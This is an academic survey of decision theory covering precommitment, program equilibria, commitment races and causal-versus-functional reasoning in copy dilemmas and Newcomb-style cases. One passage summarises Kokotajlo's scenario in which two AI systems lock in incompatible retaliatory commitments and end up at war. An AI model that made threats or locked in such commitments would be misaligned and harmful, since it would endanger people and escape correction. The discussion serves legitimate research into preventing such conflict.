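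FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. The extra test needs a stronger proof system, because proving that PrudentBot defects against a program that always defects requires showing that the ordinary system never proves the false statement that this program cooperates. The ordinary system cannot show this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

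No program does best against every opponent. For example, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everybody except PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues also ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

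A simpler method is for a program to simulate its opponent. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) avoids the endless regress with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end in outright cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. The chain has an average length of 1/*ε*. A player who switched to a program that always defects would get 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise. That averages 1 + 2*ε*, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *ε* is below one half.

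In practice, reading code has proved difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 open-source prisoner's dilemma tournament in which program analysis worked so badly that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that read each other. The models adapted their programs to what they read, and populations of them settled into approximate program equilibria. These equilibria show stability but not necessarily cooperation, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

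### When the other player cannot see the change

Duclaux and colleagues also ask how much information the programs need about each other. In their model, this can range from the other program's exact text to nothing. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. They prove that if both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without random choice are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

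A program can reward cooperation only if it can detect defection. If a player could replace a cooperative program with a defecting one that looked the same, the other player would still cooperate, and the defector would get 3 instead of 2. In experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in a model of evolution in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly assumes that people can partly see each other's dispositions.

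This remedy is not available in the clone prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows that the other began as an exact copy, but they cannot communicate, so if one rewrites itself after the copying, the other cannot detect the change or be causally affected by it. A CDT agent therefore has no more reason to turn itself into the identity-test program than into an unconditional cooperator, since its copy will never run the test on the new code.

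A defender of CDT can say that agents should make their code readable whenever they can. This is good advice, and it would help two agents with identical code that met by coincidence, if they could exchange their current programs and bind themselves to run them. It would not help against someone who relied on an old backup, as in retro blackmail. It also does not tell an agent what to do in the original game, which is a different decision problem. Meacham made this last objection to the binding excuse.

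### Commitment races

A player can also use a published, binding commitment to make demands. Suppose the first player submits a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time with an unconditional cooperator and defects against everything else. If the second player reads it before choosing, its best reply is to cooperate unconditionally, since it then gets 1.2 and would get at most 1 from anything else. The first player gets 2.4. If the second player had committed first, it could have made the same demand.

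*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that care only about the consequences of their choices want to commit before the others do. This is because such agents will make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both throw away their wheels at once, they crash.

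The same thing can happen with programs. If both players commit to the 60 per cent demand without seeing the other's program, neither faces an unconditional cooperator, so both defect and get 1. In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves them no worse off than they started. In Chicken, or when the commitments are threats to do serious damage, clashing commitments can leave both players much worse off than if neither had been able to commit.

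In Kokotajlo's account, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not strictly on clock time. An agent that thinks longer may discover the other's commitments and adapt to them, so each has a reason to commit before thinking carefully. He imagines two AI systems that both commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into war.

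Adopting an updateless theory does not remove the problem. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, perhaps before understanding what they involve. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that software could commit itself much more firmly and credibly than people can, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation.

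The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, says in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that such systems could use conditional commitments to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but could also lock in incompatible demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic. It suggests committing to retaliate against anyone who carries out a threat, so that threats are worthwhile only against those who have made no such commitment. By the post's own account, whoever commits first would still have an advantage. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, which would let each side see the other's demands and withdraw its own. However, the delay could start new races to confirm a commitment first.

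## Whether a reason to commit is a reason to act

A commitment helps only an agent that makes it in time. An agent that missed its chance can still work out what it would have bound itself to do, and some critics of CDT think it should do that. If they are right, an agent that meets its copy unprepared should cooperate, because it would have bound itself to cooperate if it had known about the copying.

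### From binding to acting

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in this way for taking only one of Newcomb's boxes even when both are transparent and full. Their argument has this general form:

1. It is rational to bind oneself to do X.
2. Whatever it is rational to bind oneself to do, it is also rational to do without having bound oneself.
3. So it is rational to do X.

They add that the agent must act this way predictably, since the commitment would have helped only because someone foresaw that the agent would keep it. They also point out that binding oneself takes foresight and can cost money. An agent that does what it would have bound itself to do gets the same benefits without the foresight or the expense.

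People who have never studied decision theory sometimes take the same step. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, most of the one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there, rather than reasoning as EDT requires. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supports taking only one box when both are transparent, although an EDT agent would take both in that case.

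A causal decision theorist accepts the first premise and denies the second, because a commitment made before the prediction influences it but taking one box afterwards does not. Similarly, a homeowner has a good reason to buy fire insurance before a fire, but paying the premium afterwards would gain him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the insurer does not decide whom to cover by predicting who would pay after a fire, and that if it did, the homeowner should pay.

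They admit that the argument from precommitment does not stand by itself. In their view, it has force because agents who act as they would have bound themselves to act end up with more. If binding were the only way to get more, they would recommend binding. The second premise therefore rests on a comparison of payoffs on which one-boxers and two-boxers disagree, and someone who rejects that comparison has little reason to accept the premise.

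### Whether a theory should endorse itself

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because, by its own standard, an agent should give up CDT for future problems but keep it for those already under way. They report that Burgess, who argued for binding oneself in Newcomb's problem, and Joyce accept this result and hold that such inconsistency over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses. They say that a theory may deserve credit for exposing its own flaws, but that if it implies its followers should drop it as soon as possible, it is a weak candidate for the correct theory.

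In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill gives a reason to doubt the test. He distinguishes a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them. A chess player wins by giving checkmate, but someone who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than someone who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by being honest and kind than by calculating the effects of each act. A standard can therefore be correct even if people do better when they don't consciously apply it.

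MacAskill recommends "global CDT", which judges acts, characters and rules alike by their expected effects. A global causalist can say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that a cooperative character is the right one to have. MacAskill favors having such a character because people play repeatedly, past cooperation brings new opportunities, and others can often tell what someone is like. None of these reasons applies to a single game against a copy that already exists and cannot see any change in the player's character.

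Passing the test would not prove much either, since alphabetical decision theory also passes it. No theory can pass it in every situation. If someone punished all followers of FDT, an FDT agent would have good reason to stop following it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT endorses itself in fair problems.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case is a standard test of the second premise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

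Once it is safe in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe, and paying would be evidence only that it had lost $1,000. If these agents know how they will choose in the city, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent pays, so it can promise sincerely to do so.

If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, the average losses are these:

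| | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver judges wrongly (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that will pay** | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| **Agent that will not pay** | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

Being able to bind itself to pay while still in the desert would therefore be worth $979,010 to a CDT agent. This ability would be valuable even with a much less perceptive driver, since an agent that will pay does better on average than one that won't if the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

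The causalist and the functional decision theorist agree on all these figures, but they disagree about whether an agent that has reached the city without binding itself should pay. The causalist says that a commitment in the desert would have caused the rescue, but that paying now only loses the agent $1,000. The functional decision theorist answers that the driver stopped because she had correctly judged how the agent's reasoning would end, and that the agent is now completing that reasoning.

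Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In each, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after seeing that it has the benefit. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these philosophers may be picturing a death in the desert in one case and a pile of money in the other, or may feel that cheating someone who saved their life is a betrayal. They conclude that intuitions about such cases are unreliable.

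That explanation also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for the second premise. If people would pay because they feel they owe the driver the money, they care about something besides their own wealth and survival. A CDT agent that cared enough about keeping its word would pay too. Testing the premise requires a hitchhiker who cares about neither the driver nor the promise, and it is less obvious that such a hitchhiker should pay.

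### When it pays to be irrational

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that it is sometimes better to be irrational. He gives the example of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts her victims extremely well but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that he will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents that refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects: "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

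Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, because it depends on which agents one compares. Among agents that have already received the demand, those that pay $1 do far better than those that refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive the demand. Schwarz agrees that an engineer choosing a decision rule for a machine should count this, since the rule affects which problems the machine will face. But he doesn't think that effect determines what the machine should do about a demand it has already received.

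The engineer would not have to abandon CDT either. Schwarz suggests building a CDT agent that is too proud to give in to blackmail, or one that cares what happens to other players. Its refusal or cooperation would then be rational by causal standards, and blackmailers who knew its character would leave it alone. But because this solution changes the agent's aims, it does not show that an agent with the original aims should have refused.

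### The toxin puzzle

The hitchhiker would be rescued if he could sincerely intend to pay. The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, is about whether someone can form an intention because it would be useful to have. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will know in the morning whether you have the money, and you can then change your mind about drinking. Under the rules, you may not bind yourself to drink, for example by hiring someone to make you do it.

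By the afternoon, drinking can no longer affect whether you get the million and will only make you ill. If you realise this tonight, you will expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend to do what you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that what we can intend depends on our reasons for the act itself, so we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us.

Someone who accepts the second premise thinks that tonight's reason for intending to drink is also a reason to drink tomorrow, so she can form the intention and collect the money. A CDT agent without another reason to drink can't do this. Critics can add the million to the list of things that agents lose by following CDT. But although it would be profitable to believe that drinking is rational, that doesn't make drinking rational.

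The puzzle also shows that a CDT agent may not even be able to sincerely intend to cooperate with its future copy. If it knows that it will be free to choose when the game comes, and that it will choose by CDT, it already expects to defect.

### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill tests the second premise with a case in which following it would be fatal. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your actions again. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explains that she predicted you would take Right.

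CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and take Right. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left even though it can see the bomb. It reasons that if its algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have done the same, so there would be no bomb and it would save $100.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring you, you should choose the option that brings you most. Expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, and here there is none. He says a similar principle would cover near certainty, in response to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of what they see.

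The argument from precommitment also leads to this verdict. Suppose avoiding death by burning is worth *D* dollars to you. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of *D*/10²⁴ dollars, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. You should therefore bind yourself to take Left unless *D* is more than 10²⁶. If an act that is rational to commit to is also rational to perform without the commitment, you should take Left even when you can see the bomb.

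FDT's defenders mostly accept this. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one of them compares his objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Losing does not show that the bet was a bad one. Almost all agents that would take Left find no bomb there and save $100. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a milder result of this kind. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and will cause $1,000,000 of damage if she is not paid. In 0.09 per cent of cases, she wrongly expects an agent to pay. Refusing therefore costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she demands, so an FDT agent refuses even when it knows that she has made one of her rare mistakes.

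However, the gambler has already placed his bet, whereas you still have a choice. He would withdraw a losing bet if he could, and nobody would call that irrational. Anyone who says you should stick to the policy anyway is assuming the second premise.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, says that FDT should do well as measured by the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objects that this standard can't be right. Suppose you once thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. By your original probabilities, he says, avocado is the better choice. A defender replies that those probabilities also favour a policy of eating whichever you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich example but does not help with the bomb, where the original probabilities favour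 ignoring what you see.

Another participant asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. If you then see a bomb, the predictor has made an error, and an updateless agent could take Right, because its output on seeing a bomb did not affect the prediction. If the simulation saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. A person who cares only about herself would still take Right, because if she is the simulation, she will vanish whichever box she takes, and if she is real, Left will kill her. The participant says that UDT can't represent this selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

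Someone else answered that even a selfish person would have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to take Left. The first participant replied that the selfish person had not done so, and that given her values it was now rational to take Right, and the other agreed. Both therefore accepted that she had a reason to commit to taking Left without accepting that she had a reason to take it.

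### Cooperating without the second premise

An agent can cooperate with its copy in the clone prisoner's dilemma and still take Right after seeing the bomb. In the clone prisoner's dilemma, it observes nothing about the copy's move before it chooses, so it doesn't have to disregard anything it can see. When it cooperates, its copy does too, and it actually gets 2. But someone who takes Left after seeing the bomb will burn to death, and the $100 goes to agents in situations that did not occur.

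The copy game would resemble Bomb if the agent saw before moving that its copy had defected. It would then know that cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. An agent could consistently cooperate without this information and defect with it, as an EDT agent does. Cooperating in the original game therefore requires taking account of the dependence between the two moves, but it does not require ignoring what one has learned.

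The argument from precommitment also doesn't justify cooperating with every copy. Its first premise is true for a CDT agent that could have bound itself before the copying, but not for unrelated agents whose programs happen to be identical. Asking instead what a TDT or FDT agent would have bound itself to do assumes the kind of dependence that a causalist rejects.

For the same reason, following FDT involves more than keeping the promises one would have made. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, his father would probably have had no children, so according to Schwarz an FDT agent has children and lives miserably. The son could never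 have committed himself early enough to influence his father's choice.

### Which theories gain from binding

One LessWrong participant has proposed a way to study commitment without first settling what is rational. The proposal expands a decision problem by adding options that let the agent fix its later acts in advance. A theory is "precommitment-stable" in the expanded problem if at least one of its highest-ranked policies uses none of these options. Followers of such a theory would lose nothing in that problem, by the theory's own standard, if the added options were removed.

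The participant claims that EDT is stable in every "formally causal" game. Roughly, a game is formally causal if the probability of any course of events depends on how the agent responds to what it observes in those events, and not on how it would have responded to something else. Evidential blackmail is not formally causal, because whether the agent hears nothing from the researcher depends partly on whether it would have paid if she had written. An EDT agent would therefore commit beforehand to refusing if it could, but without a commitment it pays when the message comes.

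The clone prisoner's dilemma seems to be formally causal, because neither player observes anything, so there is no other observation for the outcome to depend on. An EDT agent gets a payoff of 2 there without binding itself, and binding itself would not get it more.

The participant first claimed that CDT is stable in games where the outcome depends only on things the agent's decisions influence, and gave Newcomb's problem as one where it is unstable. The participant later called this treatment "problematic" and replaced it with a definition that includes the act of committing in the causal graph. Under this definition, CDT is stable if committing directly affects only the agent's later choices and acts.

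By this definition, CDT is stable in a copy game where the players can commit only after the copying, even though both defect. So a theory can be stable merely because its followers see no benefit in committing, even when both would be better off if both committed.

### Ahmed's two-step argument

CDT can also lead an agent to make two choices that it would reject as a pair. Schwarz sets out Arif Ahmed's argument for this in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Two-boxers rely on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative, and causalists use the same principle to argue for defecting against a copy. Ahmed claims that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. If CDT violates the principle for sequences, he thinks, the principle for single acts loses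 its support too.

His example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 only if a very reliable predictor expected you to take just that box. You choose one box or both. Before you learn what is inside, you must also bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. If you bet that she did, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that she did not, you win $75 or lose $25. The total payoffs are these:

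| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one, bet she was right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **Take one, bet she was wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Take both, bet she was right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take both, bet she was wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a CDT agent is confident in the predictor and bets that she was right. Because it knows this beforehand, it takes one box if it thinks she predicted one, and both if it thinks she predicted both. So it ends up with the first or third row of the table. But the fourth row is better than the first whatever she predicted, and the second is better than the third, so whichever sequence the agent follows, it knows of another that would have left it better off.

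Schwarz replies that the principle should not apply to sequences of choices, because an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. In a prisoner's dilemma, two defectors would both have been better off if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about. Likewise, an agent choosing boxes can't bring about a bet that its later self will refuse to make.

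This is consistent, but it oddly makes CDT's advice depend on whether the agent makes the two choices together or in turn, even if the agent learns nothing between them and wants the same thing throughout. Schwarz accepts this because the agent controls both acts only when it chooses them together. His reply relies on the same idea of control that leads a CDT agent to defect against its copy, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that idea.

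The example also poses a problem for the argument from precommitment. Schwarz adds the option of choosing the boxes by tossing a fair coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. If the agent had to choose a whole plan in advance, CDT would let it plan to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. That plan is worth $75 on average if each prediction is equally likely. But on the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an agent that makes the choices in turn takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and almost certainly gets $125. It would do worse by carrying out the plan it would have chosen beforehand. An EDT agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and expects about $125, whether it makes the choices together or in turn.

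## Theories that build commitment into choice

An agent that chooses step by step can abandon a plan that looked best at the start. Several philosophers have therefore built commitment into the rule of choice, so that an agent acts as if it had bound itself even when it couldn't. They do not adopt TDT or UDT, and one of them claims to still be following CDT. Whether their agents cooperate with a copy depends largely on when the commitment counts as having begun.

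### Dispositions and plans

David Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what serves it best, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves it better off than mutual defection would, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier argues that if people can partly see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers will find more partners and do better, so it is rational to become one. He adds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

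If an agent and its copy are both constrained maximisers, they will cooperate as long as each expects the other to. Each then gets 2, although it could have had 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. But if each expects the other to defect, both will defect, which is also consistent with constrained maximisation.

The timing of the change in disposition also matters. An agent that becomes a constrained maximiser before it is copied passes the disposition on to its copy, so it has an ordinary causal reason to change. If it changes after the copying, the copy cannot see the change, so by causal reasoning the agent cannot gain from it and may lose. It would get 2 instead of 3 if it expected the copy to cooperate, and 1 either way if it expected the copy to defect.

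In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, a resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if another act looks better when the time comes. McClennen holds that having made the plan is a reason to keep to it. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what its later self will want to do and considers only plans that its later self will follow. An agent that follows CDT at every step has to be sophisticated, so it cannot get itself to cooperate with its copy merely by resolving to.

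Suppose that, before being copied, a resolute agent plans to cooperate. The copy inherits the plan, both carry it out, and each gets 2. If the agent starts planning only after the copying and counts only causal effects, the best plan is to defect. If it never made a plan, it has none to stick to. Meacham notes that the theories of Gauthier and McClennen rely in this way on an earlier plan or commitment. In the case of Eve and the infinitely divided apple, these theories forbid her to keep taking pieces only if she had planned to stop.

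### The decision as a common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem within CDT. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the usual reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". He now thinks causal decision theorists have been using the wrong graph, one with a node for the act but none for the decision that causes it. Spohn adds a decision node, which stands for the agent's beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to.

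A decision can have effects besides the act itself. In the toxin puzzle, if someone firmly decides before midnight to drink the toxin, the billionaire's test detects her intention and she gets the money, and the next day she drinks. The money is worth more to her than a day's illness, so by causal reasoning she should decide to drink. Spohn requires that she really be decided, which for him includes refusing to reconsider.

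Ellery Eells had already included the decision in a graph of Newcomb's problem, with an unknown earlier factor influencing both the decision and the prediction. An agent that knows its own state of mind learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, so it takes both boxes. Spohn instead proposes that the decision causes both the act and the prediction, so deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put in the million.

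Spohn illustrates the difference with two stories about smoking. In the first, a version of the smoking lesion, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person may as well smoke. In the second, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, through some route other than smoking. Spohn says a rational person who knew this would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

Spohn also explains how to get from his graph back to one without a decision node:

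1. Remove the decision node.
2. Draw an arrow from the act to each of the decision's other effects, including any that came before the act.
3. Remove any arrows that lead into the act.

In Newcomb's problem, this produces an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. According to Spohn, the arrow represents only the common cause of the act and the prediction, not backward causation. If arrows could run only forward in time, the link between the act and an earlier effect of the decision would point into the act, and step 3 would delete it. The link between the act and a later effect would survive, even though the decision caused both effects in the same way. An agent that maximises expected utility on Spohn's reduced graph takes one box.

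The decision must come before the prediction to cause it, yet the agent in Newcomb's problem seems to start deliberating when it is already standing before the boxes. Spohn suggests that the agent was "committed to one-box all along" and discovers this by deliberating, much as people who have never thought about polar bears in Africa already believe there are none. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

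The clone prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty. If the agent decides before the copying, its decision is a common cause of both players' acts, so deciding to cooperate brings a payoff of 2 and deciding to defect brings 1. But if each player decides only after the copying, each decision causes only that player's act. The players' shared past causes both decisions, as in Eells's graph, so each player defects.

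Spohn would answer that a rational agent was already committed to cooperating, simply by being rational. CDT would have recommended deciding to cooperate if the agent had considered the question before the copying, but it does not follow that an agent that never considered the question had decided to cooperate. An agent that has always applied CDT to each act separately was, if anything, disposed to defect all along.

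### Equilibria between dependent players

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, had already tried to justify cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by redefining equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts may be correlated, and each player values an act by the expected payoff conditional on it.

Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that the other will defect if it defects, because cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that the other will defect whatever it does, because cooperating is then worth 0 and defecting 1. Exact copies can't consistently believe this, because they know that their acts will match, so mutual cooperation is the only dependency equilibrium for them.

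The calculation is the same as an EDT agent's, but Spohn also wants a causal explanation for the correlation. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), he attributes it to earlier causal interactions between the players, which are a common cause of their acts. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* likewise allows the players' linked beliefs to rest on a common cause. It considers the objection that game theorists treat players' acts as interventions that nothing inside the model causes. Spohn's decision nodes offer one answer, because they put the causes of the acts back into the graph.

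The common cause could also be an outside signal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how learning agents interact, adds a device that sends the players correlated messages. It proves that every dependency equilibrium corresponds to an equilibrium with such a device.

Two agents whose programs are identical by coincidence share no history or signal. If they know that their programs match, conditional probabilities still favour cooperation by 2 to 1. But Spohn's causal explanation does not apply, so an agent that cooperates relies only on evidential or logical dependence.

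### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's cohesive decision theory does not require an earlier plan. Its rule is to do what one would have bound oneself to do at the start, if one had been able to. The agent compares "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem it might face. A decision problem here consists of the agent's current beliefs, its values and its available acts. The value of a strategy *S* is

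CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*wᵢ* : *S*) × *iu*(*wᵢ*),

where the *wᵢ* are the possible worlds, *ic* is the agent's initial degrees of belief and *iu* its initial values. The colon leaves open how the agent supposes that it follows *S*. In the evidential version, it uses its initial beliefs conditional on following *S*. In the causal version, it considers what following *S* would bring about.

Meacham stresses that the agent needs no willpower or foresight. The agent still uses what it has learned, because its current beliefs help determine which decision problem it faces and so which act the strategy assigns. Some people ask why the agent should rank strategies by its initial beliefs rather than its present ones. Meacham replies that anyone who assumes a reasonable act must maximise expected utility by present beliefs is already assuming that the standard theory is right.

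He finds it arbitrary to rely on whatever beliefs an agent happened to have first. He prefers to read "initial" beliefs as those the agent ought to have without any evidence.

An example from Frank Arntzenius shows a problem that the evidential version can fix. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox, and the agent must bet before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent places each bet, an infallible predictor tells it whether the bet will win or lose.

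If an EDT agent hears that it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series, whereas a CDT agent always bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. If the EDT agent could bind itself before hearing anything, it would also bet on the Yankees every time, so that is what it should do under the evidential version of Meacham's theory.

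Binding does not help CDT in the same way. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that could bind itself at any moment of its life would still take both boxes, because it could never influence the prediction.

His paper does not discuss copies, but one can apply the theory to them. An agent that follows the evidential version cooperates with any exact copy or twin, since following a cooperative strategy is evidence that the other player does too. The causal version is harder to apply, because its recommendation depends on what else would have been different if the agent had followed another strategy. The agent cooperates if the strategy is part of a program that is later copied, because both players would then have acted differently. It defects if only its own acts would have been different. The updateless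 causal agents of MacDermott and colleagues defect against their twins for this reason.

Meacham also sketches a "global" version, in which the agent chooses one strategy for every possible agent and then plays its own part. This doesn't make selfish twins cooperate, although it seems suited to twins who have never interacted. It coordinates agents that want the same outcome, but selfish players in the clone prisoner's dilemma want different ones. Each prefers to defect while the other cooperates, which brings it 3, so both defect.

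Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory also has awkward consequences. An alcoholic who follows it should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

### The great commitment

Schmied would keep standard decision theory unchanged and add a separate subject, "commitment theory". Decision theory would determine which choices are rational, and commitment theory would determine how we should make our future selves act irrationally. The central proposal is a "great commitment", in which we commit as soon as possible to always doing what it would have been good to have committed to doing.

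Schmied thinks people can make such a commitment. Someone who tells herself at night to get up early often does, even if she no longer feels like it in the morning. He describes the change as a new sense of acting correctly, something like loyalty to one's past self. He considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment in MacAskill's bomb case, where it means burning to death.

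The commitment is deliberately vague. Schmied says people can work out later what counts as "good to have been precommitted to", and he regards working this out as the research programme of commitment theory. One reader asked whether they had just committed to always saying $9 in a game about dividing $10.

According to Schmied, anyone who makes the commitment becomes, for practical purposes, an FDT agent. In the clone prisoner's dilemma, this is true only with a further assumption. Schmied separates the question of how an agent should work out what depends on its choice from the question of whether it should set aside what it has observed. His commitment settles only the second question, and he accepts that the right choice in the clone dilemma depends on the first.

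Spohn's work belongs under the first question in this scheme. Schmied considers Meacham's theory the academic theory closest to FDT. He objects that Meacham has to call it "rational" to burn to death in the bomb case, and that the theory seems somewhat unmotivated when presented as a decision theory. Schmied does not think his own framing is ultimately right either. He offers it to people who find FDT's claims absurd but might accept its advice.

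### Whether this is UDT under another name

Suppose a CDT agent resolves to do whatever it would have committed itself to do, and somehow keeps the resolution. UDT's supporters sometimes describe their theory in almost the same words. Schmied quotes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote in 2019 that UDT recommends "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". But the resolution leaves open when the earlier self would have made the commitment, and whether to count only what the commitment would have caused. The answers produce different theories:

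| Moment from which the agent judges | Counts causal effects | Counts logical dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **The present** | CDT | TDT |
| **The time of the resolution** | Son-of-CDT | The great commitment with logical counterfactuals |
| **Before any observations** | Updateless CDT | UDT |

The resolution is therefore UDT under another name only if the agent judges from before its observations and counts logical dependence.

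If an agent counts only causal effects, how it treats its copy depends on the moment from which it judges its policy. Suppose the agent begins to run on Monday, someone copies it on Wednesday, and the two players meet on Friday. If it judges from Monday, its policy would affect both players, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. By Thursday, after the copying, its policy would affect only one player, so defecting is better by 1.

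The rule must therefore specify when the imagined commitment is made. In the discussion of Schmied's post, a commenter suggests imagining that one had committed at any time before learning about the problem. If the agent learns about the copying only on Friday morning, both Monday and Thursday qualify, but causal reasoning leads to opposite choices for the two days. Under logical dependence, the agent cooperates whichever day it chooses.

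Updateless CDT avoids this ambiguity by always judging from the start, but it still misses some links. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it pays the researcher in retro blackmail, where the researcher relies on code that already existed when the agent began to run.

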